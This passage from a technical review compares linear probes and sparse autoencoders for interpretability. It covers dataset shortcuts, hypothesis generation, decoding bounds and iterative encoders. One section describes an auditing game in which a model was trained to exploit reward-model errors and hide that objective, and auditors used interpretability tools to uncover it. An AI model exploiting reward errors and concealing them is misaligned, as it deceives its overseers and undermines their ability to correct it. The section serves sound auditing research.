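Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to look for unsuspected shortcuts in their 113 datasets. For each dataset, they found the latent that best predicted the label and generated a description of it. One dataset required distinguishing human writing from text by ChatGPT-3.5. A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the texts and found that the AI-written ones more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a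 space. A probe on the last token could therefore score well without detecting anything about writing style. In another dataset, a latent described as responding to strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.78.

Latents also helped to explain a failure to generalize from English to French. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one, so it was detecting an English expression more than the idea of a living room.

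However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe could expose the punctuation shortcut too. They ran the logistic regression for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks. Sparse autoencoders still have a practical advantage because descriptions of many latents are already available online. They may also reveal several shortcuts at once, because researchers can inspect each latent separately, while a probe combines everything into one score.

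The same study found wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences that people have labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation did not match the labels were indeed ungrammatical. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences. The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote. The vote differed from 25% of the original labels, compared with 13% in an earlier check by people.

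On the sentences where the vote and the original labels disagreed, the single latent was the most accurate classifier, followed by an SAE probe with 128 latents and then, well behind, logistic regression. Here the sparser classifiers showed the expected resistance to wrong labels, which made the latent useful for finding suspicious ones. But all three had about the same overall accuracy in classifying grammar when scored on the corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were correct.

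### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the mixed record of sparse autoencoders can be explained by separating tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. Detecting texts about dogs or making a model less sycophantic starts from a known concept, while asking what makes people click on a headline is a search for an unknown one. The concept is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers her question. She may be familiar with surprise, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks.

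The main negative results involve known concepts. They include the 113 detection tasks, the detection and steering tests in *AxBench*, and an attempt to remove a model's knowledge of biosecurity. Peng and colleagues classify hypothesis generation as a search for unknown concepts. They do the same for work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how a language model reaches its output. In one example, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, latents for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. A probe for "rabbit" could have detected the plan, but only if someone had already suspected that word.

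Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. When the concept is known, there are good alternatives that don't lose information in reconstruction, but few methods can list candidates when it is unknown. Errors also matter less in discovery. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector of surprise, but it can still give a researcher the idea to study surprise. She can then label headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis without using the latent again.

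The division between the two groups has some exceptions. Peng and colleagues themselves cite increasingly positive results on known concepts, including steering with carefully chosen latents, and SAE probes also did better on most tasks in OpenAI's monitoring experiments, described above. Some projects belong to both groups. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) first discovers which cues give away AI-written text, then reports that those cues make strong classifiers. Logistic regression could also find a shortcut in a dataset, even though this is a search for an unknown concept.

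Peng and colleagues proposed the distinction after most of these results had appeared, and they had produced one of their two main positive examples themselves. Their argument gives a good reason to expect sparse autoencoders to be more useful for discovery, but the examples alone can't establish this. As they acknowledge, a reader could also accept the distinction and still conclude that the most important problems involve known concepts.

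### Generating hypotheses from text

The most direct evidence for discovery comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, takes a set of texts with an outcome for each, such as headlines with their click rates, and returns statements about what predicts the outcome. It has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that a language model computes for a whole text.
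2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that leaves only a few of them with nonzero weights.
3. Show a language model texts that activate each selected latent strongly and texts that don't, and ask it to describe the difference. The description is the hypothesis.

Only the second step uses the outcome. A linear probe on the embeddings could also predict clicks, but it would combine everything that attracts readers into a single vector. The latents split this mixture into parts that a person can name and test separately.

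Step 3 can go wrong if the description doesn't match the latent. Movva and colleagues derive a limit on how much this costs. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the description, and let Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictive value of the latent is the difference in average outcome between texts that activate it and texts that don't:

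S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the description. Then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]).

Precision and recall measure how well the description and the latent agree. Suppose that headlines that activate a latent receive scores 0.20 higher on average, and that the latent is active on 5% of headlines and its description also fits 5%, with precision and recall of 0.9. Then δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, and the description must have a predictive value of at least 0.095. If precision and recall were only 0.8, δ would be 0.21 and the formula would not guarantee that the description has any predictive value. So a good hypothesis needs both a predictive latent and an accurate description.

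Movva and colleagues tested the method by relating headlines to engagement, speeches in the US Congress to the speaker's party, and restaurant reviews to ratings. Of the method's 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, while none of the three baseline methods produced more than 24. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock received more engagement, and those with a question for the reader received less. On artificial tasks with known answers, the method's F1 was at least 0.06 higher than the baselines'. It also ran more than ten times faster than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. Peng and colleagues add that it did better than a version that selected entries of the embedding directly, without the autoencoder. This suggests that the dictionary itself contributed to the result.

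A significant hypothesis can still be misleading. One hypothesis was that Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy more often than Republicans do. If the sample contained many Democratic speeches from years when Congress was debating tax cuts, the difference could partly reflect the year. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by adding variables such as the year to the regression in step 2. But the researcher has to name these variables, which requires some of the prior knowledge that the method was meant to avoid.

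Researchers have also used latents to compare the writing of different language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that two chat models differed by 46 percentage points in how often they politely offered further help. Other hypotheses in the study were about corrupted characters and punctuation placement. The differences are real, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth knowing about.

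### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested discovery on a language model instead of a collection of texts. Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, in an exercise its designers called an auditing game. The model exploited systematic errors in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and concealed that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

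*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from the harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to the dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide the reason. An auditor might notice the chocolate quickly, but to win she has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. She can't train a probe for this explanation until she suspects it.

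Researchers later gave the same task to auditing agents, language models that carry out the whole investigation. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were both key to the agents' success. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one whose data did not. They worry that a sparse autoencoder may essentially be a complicated form of semantic search, retrieving incriminating text that a simpler tool could find.

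In their own experiments, simple search worked very well. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from later training and looked mainly there. Search also requires access to the training data, and it may fail if the harmful material is very rare or if no particular document caused the problem.

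### Explanations in plain language

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders as another way to find unknown concepts without labels. Where a sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a few latents, a natural language autoencoder describes it with a few paragraphs of text. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation x and writes an explanation. The reconstructor R receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce

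‖x − R(V(x))‖².

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs it became gibberish. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries another language model had written, then penalised the verbaliser for diverging too far from that starting point. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The method helped researchers solve a problem during the testing of Claude Opus 4.6, when an early version sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. It is hard to see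 which concept they would have chosen to probe for beforehand.

The researchers returned to the auditing game for a more systematic test. They used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and varied whether it could use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or training-data search. Both autoencoders had been trained on generic data without the invented documents. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

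The natural language autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining data, which already did well with search alone. It mainly helped agents connect odd habits to their causes, since it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably improve the results with any combination of tools. It had latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but agents did not find one for reward-model bias. The hidden objective was an unknown concept in the sense used by Peng and colleagues, so by their account the sparse autoencoder should have done well. A sparse autoencoder can reveal only concepts that have latents, and rare concepts often don't.

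The comparison was not entirely even. The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which could favour agents that relied on it. The choice of layer mattered too, as explanations from a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not reward models.

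Natural language autoencoders can also produce false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one autoencoder's output cited a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check such claims against the text, but has no equivalent check for claims about the model's reasoning. Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Probes and sparse autoencoders are much less able to do this because each reading comes from a simple operation on the activation.

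Those simpler methods also take far less compute. Training a natural language autoencoder on the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They suggest using the explanations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

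## How many features can a linear readout recover?

A linear readout estimates each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's probe vector. A single linear probe reads out one feature, and the encoder of a sparse autoencoder begins by reading out thousands or millions. How well this works depends mainly on k, the number of features active at once. To be accurate on every possible text, a readout needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as the square of k. If it can fail on a small share of texts, the number only needs to grow in proportion to k. Methods that search for a sparse explanation of each activation can work with fewer dimensions, but only if they have the right dictionary.

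### Storing features and reading them

Linear accessibility, the stronger of the two claims that Garg and colleagues separate, requires more than x = Az. There must also be probe vectors that satisfy

|bᵢ · x − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every text, where ε is the largest acceptable error and feature values lie between −1 and 1.

The three colours from the first section satisfy linear representation but not linear accessibility. Their representation vectors add up to zero, so their dot products with any probe vector also add up to zero. A probe that gives 1 for pure red must therefore give a negative reading for at least one of pure green and pure blue.

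The activation still determines the amounts. A mixture of 1 red and 0.2 green has the activation (0.9, 0.173), and every list of amounts with this activation has the form (1 + t, 0.2 + t, t). Since amounts can't be negative, the list with the smallest total has t = 0, which gives the true mixture. Basis pursuit generalises this search by picking the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists z′ with Az′ = x. This decoding is nonlinear, because the answer for the sum of two activations need not be the sum of the two answers.

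### How many dimensions does each kind of decoding need?

For m features with at most k active, three results describe the number of dimensions d:

- With nonlinear decoding, order k log(m/k) dimensions suffice.
- With linear decoding, order k² log m dimensions suffice.
- Linear decoding requires at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

"Order" means up to a constant factor, which for linear decoding depends on ε. The result for nonlinear decoding comes from compressed sensing, the study of how few measurements are needed to determine a sparse signal. Garg and colleagues proved the two results for linear decoding.

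The argument for nonlinear decoding uses a random matrix A. Two different k-sparse lists differ by a list with at most 2k nonzero entries. If multiplying by A never shrinks such a difference to almost nothing, two different lists can't produce the same activation. For any one set of features, the probability that a random A lacks this property falls exponentially as d grows. The property has to hold for every set, so d must grow with the logarithm of the number of sets, which is roughly k log(m/k). With a million features and 100 active, there are about 10⁴⁴² sets, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 1,000. A stricter version of this property ensures that basis pursuit finds the right list.

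To show that order k² log m dimensions suffice for linear decoding, Garg and colleagues use each representation vector as its own probe vector. If all the vectors have length 1 and no two have a dot product larger than ε/k, then k active features can't shift a reading by more than ε. Vectors with random entries of ±1/√d usually meet this condition. The probability that a given pair has a dot product larger than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2), and there are about m²/2 pairs. Setting μ = ε/k shows that suitable vectors exist once d exceeds

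4k² ln(m)/ε².

For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d.

The lower bound must hold for any probe vectors, including ones that point away from the representation vectors. The proof considers the m × m table of products bᵢ · aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair in which one feature interferes with the reading of the other by more than ε/k.

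If we draw a line between every such pair, Turán's theorem from graph theory implies that there must be many lines. At least one probe therefore receives interference from at least 2k features, and at least k of those shift its reading in the same direction. On a text with exactly k of the features that shift it the same way, and no others, the probe's error exceeds ε.

### A million features

Suppose a layer stores a million features. The table uses natural logarithms and sets the unknown constants to 1.

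| Formula | 10 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| k ln(m/k), enough for nonlinear decoding | 115 | 920 |
| (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), required for linear decoding | 500 | 20,000 |
| k² ln m, enough for linear decoding | 1,400 | 138,000 |

With 100 active features, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding needs about 20,000. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 dimensions. The estimated requirements could change a lot with the true constants, so the table is mainly useful for showing how they grow. Having ten times as many active features multiplies the requirement by 8 for nonlinear decoding and by 40 to 100 for linear decoding.

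The proof that k² log m dimensions suffice gives a constant. With ε = 0.5, this works out to about 22,000 dimensions for 10 active features and 2.2 million for 100. The second figure is useless because a million dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own.

Another problem with the figure of 20,000 is that it illustrates the formula but is not a proven minimum. The lower bound applies only if ε is greater than √5 · k^1.5/√m. This threshold is 0.07 for 10 active features but 2.2 for 100, which is larger than the feature values themselves. Garg and colleagues state a related theorem, for features that are either 0 or 1, whenever k is below √m, which would include 100 active features. But the proof relies on the same result by Alon and seems to need m to exceed about 4k³, which is 4 million for 100 active features.

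### What a typical text requires

The lower bound depends on texts, which may be very rare, in which k features all shift one reading in the same direction. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) shows that if the set of active features is fixed and the representation vectors point in random directions, order k log m dimensions are enough for linear decoding with high probability.

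Vompa also uses each representation vector as its own probe vector. If all vectors have length 1, the reading of feature i is

aᵢ · x = zᵢ + I, where I = Σⱼ zⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ)

and the sum covers the other active features. I is the interference, and the derivation limits how often it is large:

1. For random directions, each overlap u = aᵢ · aⱼ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d. For any λ, the average of e^(λu) is at most e^(λ²/2d).
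2. The overlaps are independent once aᵢ is fixed, and no feature value exceeds 1 in size. The average of e^(λI) is therefore at most e^(kλ²/2d).
3. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average. It implies that I reaches ε with a probability of at most e^(−λε + kλ²/2d). The best choice, λ = dε/k, makes this e^(−dε²/2k).
4. Interference is equally likely to be negative, so the probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−dε²/2k).
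5. The probability that any of m readings fails is at most m times as large.

To keep the overall failure rate below δ, it is therefore enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For one feature chosen in advance, the last step is unnecessary and m drops out:

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2/δ).

If 100 of a million features are active and there is no noise, an allowed error of 0.5 makes the factor 2k/ε² equal to 800. At a failure rate of 1%, the full readout then needs 800 × 19.1, or about 15,300 dimensions, and a probe for one chosen feature needs 800 × 5.3, or about 4,200. These figures are calculated from the lemma and don't appear in Vompa. With the 3,500 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, the same formulas allow about 80 active features for one probe and a little over 20 for the full readout.

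The requirement is lower than in the worst case because most of the interference cancels. If k features shift a reading in random directions, their combined effect grows with √k, rather than with k as it would if they all shifted it the same way. With 15,300 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.08, so an error of 0.5 would be more than six standard deviations.

Vompa checked the reasoning in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active, running 40,000 trials for each setting. When failures were rare, a normal approximation of the interference closely predicted their frequency. In the million-feature example, this approximation lowers the requirements to about 13,000 and 2,700 dimensions. Noise raises the requirements because it uses up part of the acceptable error. Setting aside half of the 0.5 acceptable error for noise quadruples the number of dimensions the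 formula requires, to about 61,000 for the full readout.

The assumption of random directions may not hold in a trained network. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar representation vectors. This overlap helps the readings when both features are present but causes errors in unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". The guarantee also requires that the active features be chosen without regard to the directions. Vompa says the connection between these results and how language models work is speculative.

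### Why one probe has an easier task

With 4,200 dimensions, each reading in the example has at most a 1% chance of failing, which may be good enough for a single probe. But a readout of a million features could average up to 10,000 wrong readings per text, when only 100 features are present. The normal approximation gives about 1,100 errors. Roughly half would be false positives, more than five times the number of features present. For the whole readout to be right on 99% of texts, the simple bound above requires each reading to fail at most once in 100 million.

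A probe can therefore detect its concept well in activations where a full readout would wrongly report hundreds of absent features as present. Training can also tilt the probe's vector away from the features that interfere most often with its concept, an advantage that Vompa's readings lack because they all use bᵢ = aᵢ.

### Why one-pass encoders share the limit

An ordinary sparse autoencoder adds an offset to each dot product and applies a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that these steps hardly increase the number of features it can distinguish. Suppose a latent is positive exactly when its feature is present. A ReLU never turns a lower score into a higher output, so every text with the feature must have a larger dot product than every text without it. A linear probe could therefore separate the two groups with a threshold on the dot product. The same argument holds for any activation function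 that never decreases.

Their lower bound for 0-or-1 features covers this task, so the required number of dimensions still grows almost as fast as the square of k. An offset and a ReLU can remove interference in some cases, as they did for the tennis latent earlier, but they don't change this growth rate.

The argument doesn't cover TopK encoders, because whether a TopK latent is active also depends on the other latents' scores, but Vompa places them in the same category. All the scores still come from one linear step, and interference can rank an absent feature above a present one.

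Per-sample inference solves an optimisation problem for each activation, while a trained encoder applies the same fixed formula to every activation. The accuracy lost by using the formula is called the amortisation gap. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that a one-pass encoder always has such a gap if it has to handle every combination of two or more active features, even where compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery. However many latents the encoder has, their scores come from only d dimensions, and applying a separate nonlinear function to each score can't make up for the missing dimensions. The colour encoder had this kind of gap when it returned (0.9, 0, 0) for a true mixture of (1, 0.2, 0).

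The proof doesn't show how large the gap is in practice. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that a more powerful encoder would not close the gap without good training.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. They matched each true feature to a latent and averaged the correlations between their values, a score called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, per-sample inference scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder. When the methods were given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary one, and optimisation that started from the ordinary encoder's output scored highest. The gap was larger in a test with 1,000 features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026)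 reports that autoencoders had an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5 on its own artificial data, however many dimensions the activations had.

O'Neill and colleagues had a language model describe latents for GPT-2, then scored how well the descriptions predicted the latents' activity. The median F1 was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary encoder and per-sample inference. This suggests that a more complex encoder need not produce less interpretable latents, but it doesn't show that the latents match the network's own features. The researchers also had not optimised per-sample inference for an experiment of this size.

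### Encoders that take several steps

An encoder can get past the limit of a single linear step by also encoding what its first estimate leaves unexplained. Matching pursuit does this one latent at a time. In the colour example, the first two steps give 0.9 of red and 0.15 of green, leaving a remainder of (0.075, 0.043). A second pass over both colours adds 0.075 of red and 0.0375 of green, for totals of 0.975 and 0.1875. Each further pass divides the errors by four, so the amounts approach the true values of 1 and 0.2.

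Each step uses only dot products, but the whole procedure is nonlinear because the remainder depends on which latents the earlier steps chose. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) turns the procedure into an autoencoder, MP-SAE, by training the dictionary through the full sequence of steps. MP-SAE uses the dictionary vectors for both reading and writing, so it needs no separate encoder vectors. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, matching pursuit can recover the right latents even from a dictionary with strong overlaps, provided the overlaps stay within small groups.

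Vompa's IHT-SAE, named after a method called iterative hard thresholding, revises all the latents together. It starts with the latent values h from an ordinary TopK encoder. Leaving out the offset, each iteration then computes

r = x − Dh

h ← TopK(h + ηDᵀr)

and sets any negative values to zero. Here r is the unexplained remainder, D is the dictionary and η is a learned step size. Unlike matching pursuit, IHT-SAE can drop a latent that it chose by mistake. It can also run for any number of iterations with the same k, while matching pursuit needs at least k steps to activate k latents.

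Vompa compared the designs on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with at most 32 active latents. The table shows the share of variance explained and how much the model's loss rose when reconstructions replaced its activations.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: rise in loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
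| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative designs cut the rise in loss by about half or more. On Qwen3-4B, MP-SAE cut it by more than half, but IHT-SAE with 16 iterations did worse than a single pass. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large latent values in the language model, which matching pursuit can subtract first. These values may also be why all the designs explain nearly the same share of the variance on Qwen3-4B. Both iterative designs need more computation than a single pass. Each IHT-SAE iteration takes about as much as a full TopK pass, and 32 MP-SAE steps take about as much as 16 IHT-SAE iterations.

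*From Flat to Hierarchical* also found that, on four image models, MP-SAE explained more variance than other autoencoders with the same number of active latents. On artificial data with 11 general concepts, three of which had three subtypes each, ordinary autoencoders showed absorption, and a matryoshka autoencoder distorted the relationships between subtypes. MP-SAE recovered both the general concepts and the subtypes when the overlap between concepts was low or moderate, but not when it was high. The researchers intended MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchies of concepts, not as a generally superior design.

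### Does better encoding find better features?

Lower reconstruction error is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on artificial activations with 768 dimensions and 16,384 known features, about 34 of them active at a time. The features were represented exactly linearly, but they also had correlations and hierarchies. MP-SAE reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and MP-SAE explained more of the variance while its feature recovery got worse. It was using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

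Compressed sensing guarantees that a search can recover sparse values when A is known. An autoencoder has to learn its dictionary while recovering the values, and a more flexible encoder can make a wrong dictionary reconstruct well. This may be why simple encoders have been hard to outperform.

The same benchmark suggests that the limit on linear readouts is not the main reason autoencoders do worse than probes. Logistic regression on the activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, while the best autoencoder, a matryoshka design, reached about 0.88. The activations therefore had enough dimensions for accurate linear reading. Yet they had only about half of the roughly 1,400 that Vompa's formula gives as sufficient for reading one feature when 34 are active, with an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%. The formula does not give a minimum, and the trained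 probes could probably avoid interference from the most common features.

When Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder, they worried that a stronger one might also find features that the network itself can't use. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer begins with only as many linear probes as it has neurons, so it can't read every stored feature separately. O'Neill and colleagues think it is too strict to allow only simple encoders, since the activations are complex and result from several rounds of computation in earlier layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out iterative sparse decoding, but it is unknown whether trained language models do so.

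## Do the two methods still work on new combinations of features?

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders can both do well on familiar data but fail when the same features occur in new combinations, as in the earlier example of "Christmas in July". In tests on artificial data, an algorithm that solves for the sparse code of each activation separately avoided most of these failures, but only when it had a good dictionary. There is much less evidence from real language models.

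### A boundary that bends

In a compositional shift, the same features occur in different combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features, two of which are active in each example. In the training data, features 1 and 2 occur together, and so do features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. The task is to tell whether the value of feature 1 is above 0.5.

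The three colours from the first section show what goes wrong. Let red be feature 1, green feature 2 and blue feature 3, with amounts r, g and b between 0 and 1. If x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates of the activation, the formula

r = x₁ + 0.577x₂

gives the exact amount of red in every mixture of red and green. For a mixture of green and blue, it gives −b, which is never above 0.5. A linear probe that uses this formula therefore makes no errors in training. But for a mixture of red and blue, the formula gives r − b. A mixture of 0.9 red and 0.6 blue gets a reading of 0.3, and the probe wrongly answers "no". If all amounts between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probe misses three quarters of the test mixtures with more than 0.5 red, and its accuracy is 62.5%.

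Barin Pacela and colleagues describe the danger as a shortcut. Feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in training, so a classifier can succeed by tracking features that go with feature 2 instead of isolating feature 1. The shortcut differs slightly in the colour example, because every training mixture contains green. There, the probe treats blue as evidence against red, which works as long as red and blue never appear together.

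No other linear probe would solve the problem. In terms of the feature values, the boundary r = 0.5 is flat. In the plane of activations, it starts at (0.5, 0) and runs in the direction of green for red-green mixtures and in the direction of blue for red-blue mixtures. It has a corner, and a straight line can follow only one of the two arms. The correct formula for all three pairs is nonlinear:

r = max(0, x₁ + 0.577|x₂|).

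Superposition causes the corner. If the three vectors pointed in independent directions in a three-dimensional space, one linear formula would be right for every combination.

The paper derives the probe's accuracy for a range of angles, with the vector of feature 1 (red) twice as long as the other two. At 120 degrees, its formula gives 75%, up from 62.5%, because interference from blue matters less when the red vector is longer. All the errors are false negatives, so if feature 1 stood for dangerous content, the probe would miss some of it but raise no false alarms.

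### Solving for each activation separately

The alternative that Barin Pacela and colleagues propose is per-sample inference with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Given an activation x and a dictionary D, FISTA finds the latent values h that minimise

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

It starts with all values at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Continue in the direction of the last change: q = h + β(h − h′), where h′ is the previous estimate and β follows a fixed schedule.
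2. Compute what q leaves unexplained and adjust the values to reduce it: u = q + ηDᵀ(x − Dq), where η is the step size.
3. Move every entry of u towards zero by ηλ, and set it to zero if it would cross zero. The result is the new h.

Like IHT-SAE, FISTA revises all the values at every iteration, so it can correct earlier mistakes. The problem is convex, so with a small enough step size FISTA approaches the lowest possible loss from any starting point.

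The one-pass encoder missed the green in the mixture of 1 red and 0.2 green. With λ = 0.03, η = 2/3 and negative amounts set to zero, the first three iterations of FISTA give 0.58, 0.77 and 0.86 for red. Green appears in the third iteration, at 0.06, once the estimate of red accounts for enough of the activation. The values settle at 0.94 red and 0.14 green, and a smaller λ would bring them closer to the true amounts. The numbers are the same for 1 red and 0.2 blue, with blue in place of green. This pair is missing from the training data, but that doesn't affect the result because FISTA uses only the activation and the dictionary.

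When the dictionary is unknown, a classical method that the paper calls DL-FISTA learns it by alternating between two tasks. It runs FISTA with the current dictionary, then holds the latent values fixed and adjusts the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. The main comparison has four groups:

| Method | Source of the dictionary | How it finds the latent values |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA with the true dictionary | Given by the researchers | Solves for each activation |
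| DL-FISTA | Learned by alternation | Solves for each activation |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned together with an encoder | One pass through the encoder |
| FISTA with a frozen dictionary | Taken from a trained autoencoder | Solves for each activation |

### Results with up to 10,000 features

The larger experiments used between 50 and 10,000 artificial features, with 10 active at a time. The label was again whether feature 1 was above 0.5. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. Features from the second half also appeared in training, but never with feature 1. To compare accuracy, the researchers trained the same kind of logistic classifier on each method's latent values and trained an ordinary probe on the activations.

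With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was at least 0.95, and its accuracy on new combinations was about 0.97. For up to 500 features, DL-FISTA learned a good dictionary and had an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. At larger sizes, DL-FISTA's dictionary got much worse and the method fell behind the probe. By 10,000 features, its MCC was only about 0.3. It still did about equally well on familiar and new combinations, so the shift to new combinations did not cause the decline. The autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

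More training data helped DL-FISTA much more than the autoencoders. With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raised DL-FISTA's MCC from about 0.5 to 0.98. Its accuracy on new combinations was then 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. ReLU and TopK autoencoders improved only slightly, even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU autoencoder's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

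The collapse at larger sizes may partly reflect a lack of data, and not just the number of features. All the size comparisons used 5,000 training examples, so each feature was active in about 100 examples on average when there were 500 features, but in only about 5 when there were 10,000. In the experiment with 100 features, DL-FISTA did well when each feature was active about 100 times and poorly when it was active about 10 times.

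The artificial data were also especially hard for linear probes. The researchers set the number of dimensions close to the minimum for nonlinear decoding, roughly 140 for 10,000 features. Linear readouts need more dimensions, as the previous section explained, and real networks may have more than this minimum. Logistic regression read the most common features accurately in the SynthSAEBench data, which had more dimensions, but that benchmark did not withhold any combinations from training.

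Even in this difficult setting, a single feature could remain readable. With 10,000 features, a linear readout trained on the true feature values had an MCC of only 0.07, but its AUROC for feature 1 on new combinations was still about 0.93. The MCC averages over all the features, but a researcher looking for one concept needs to read only one of them.

### Is the dictionary or the encoder to blame?

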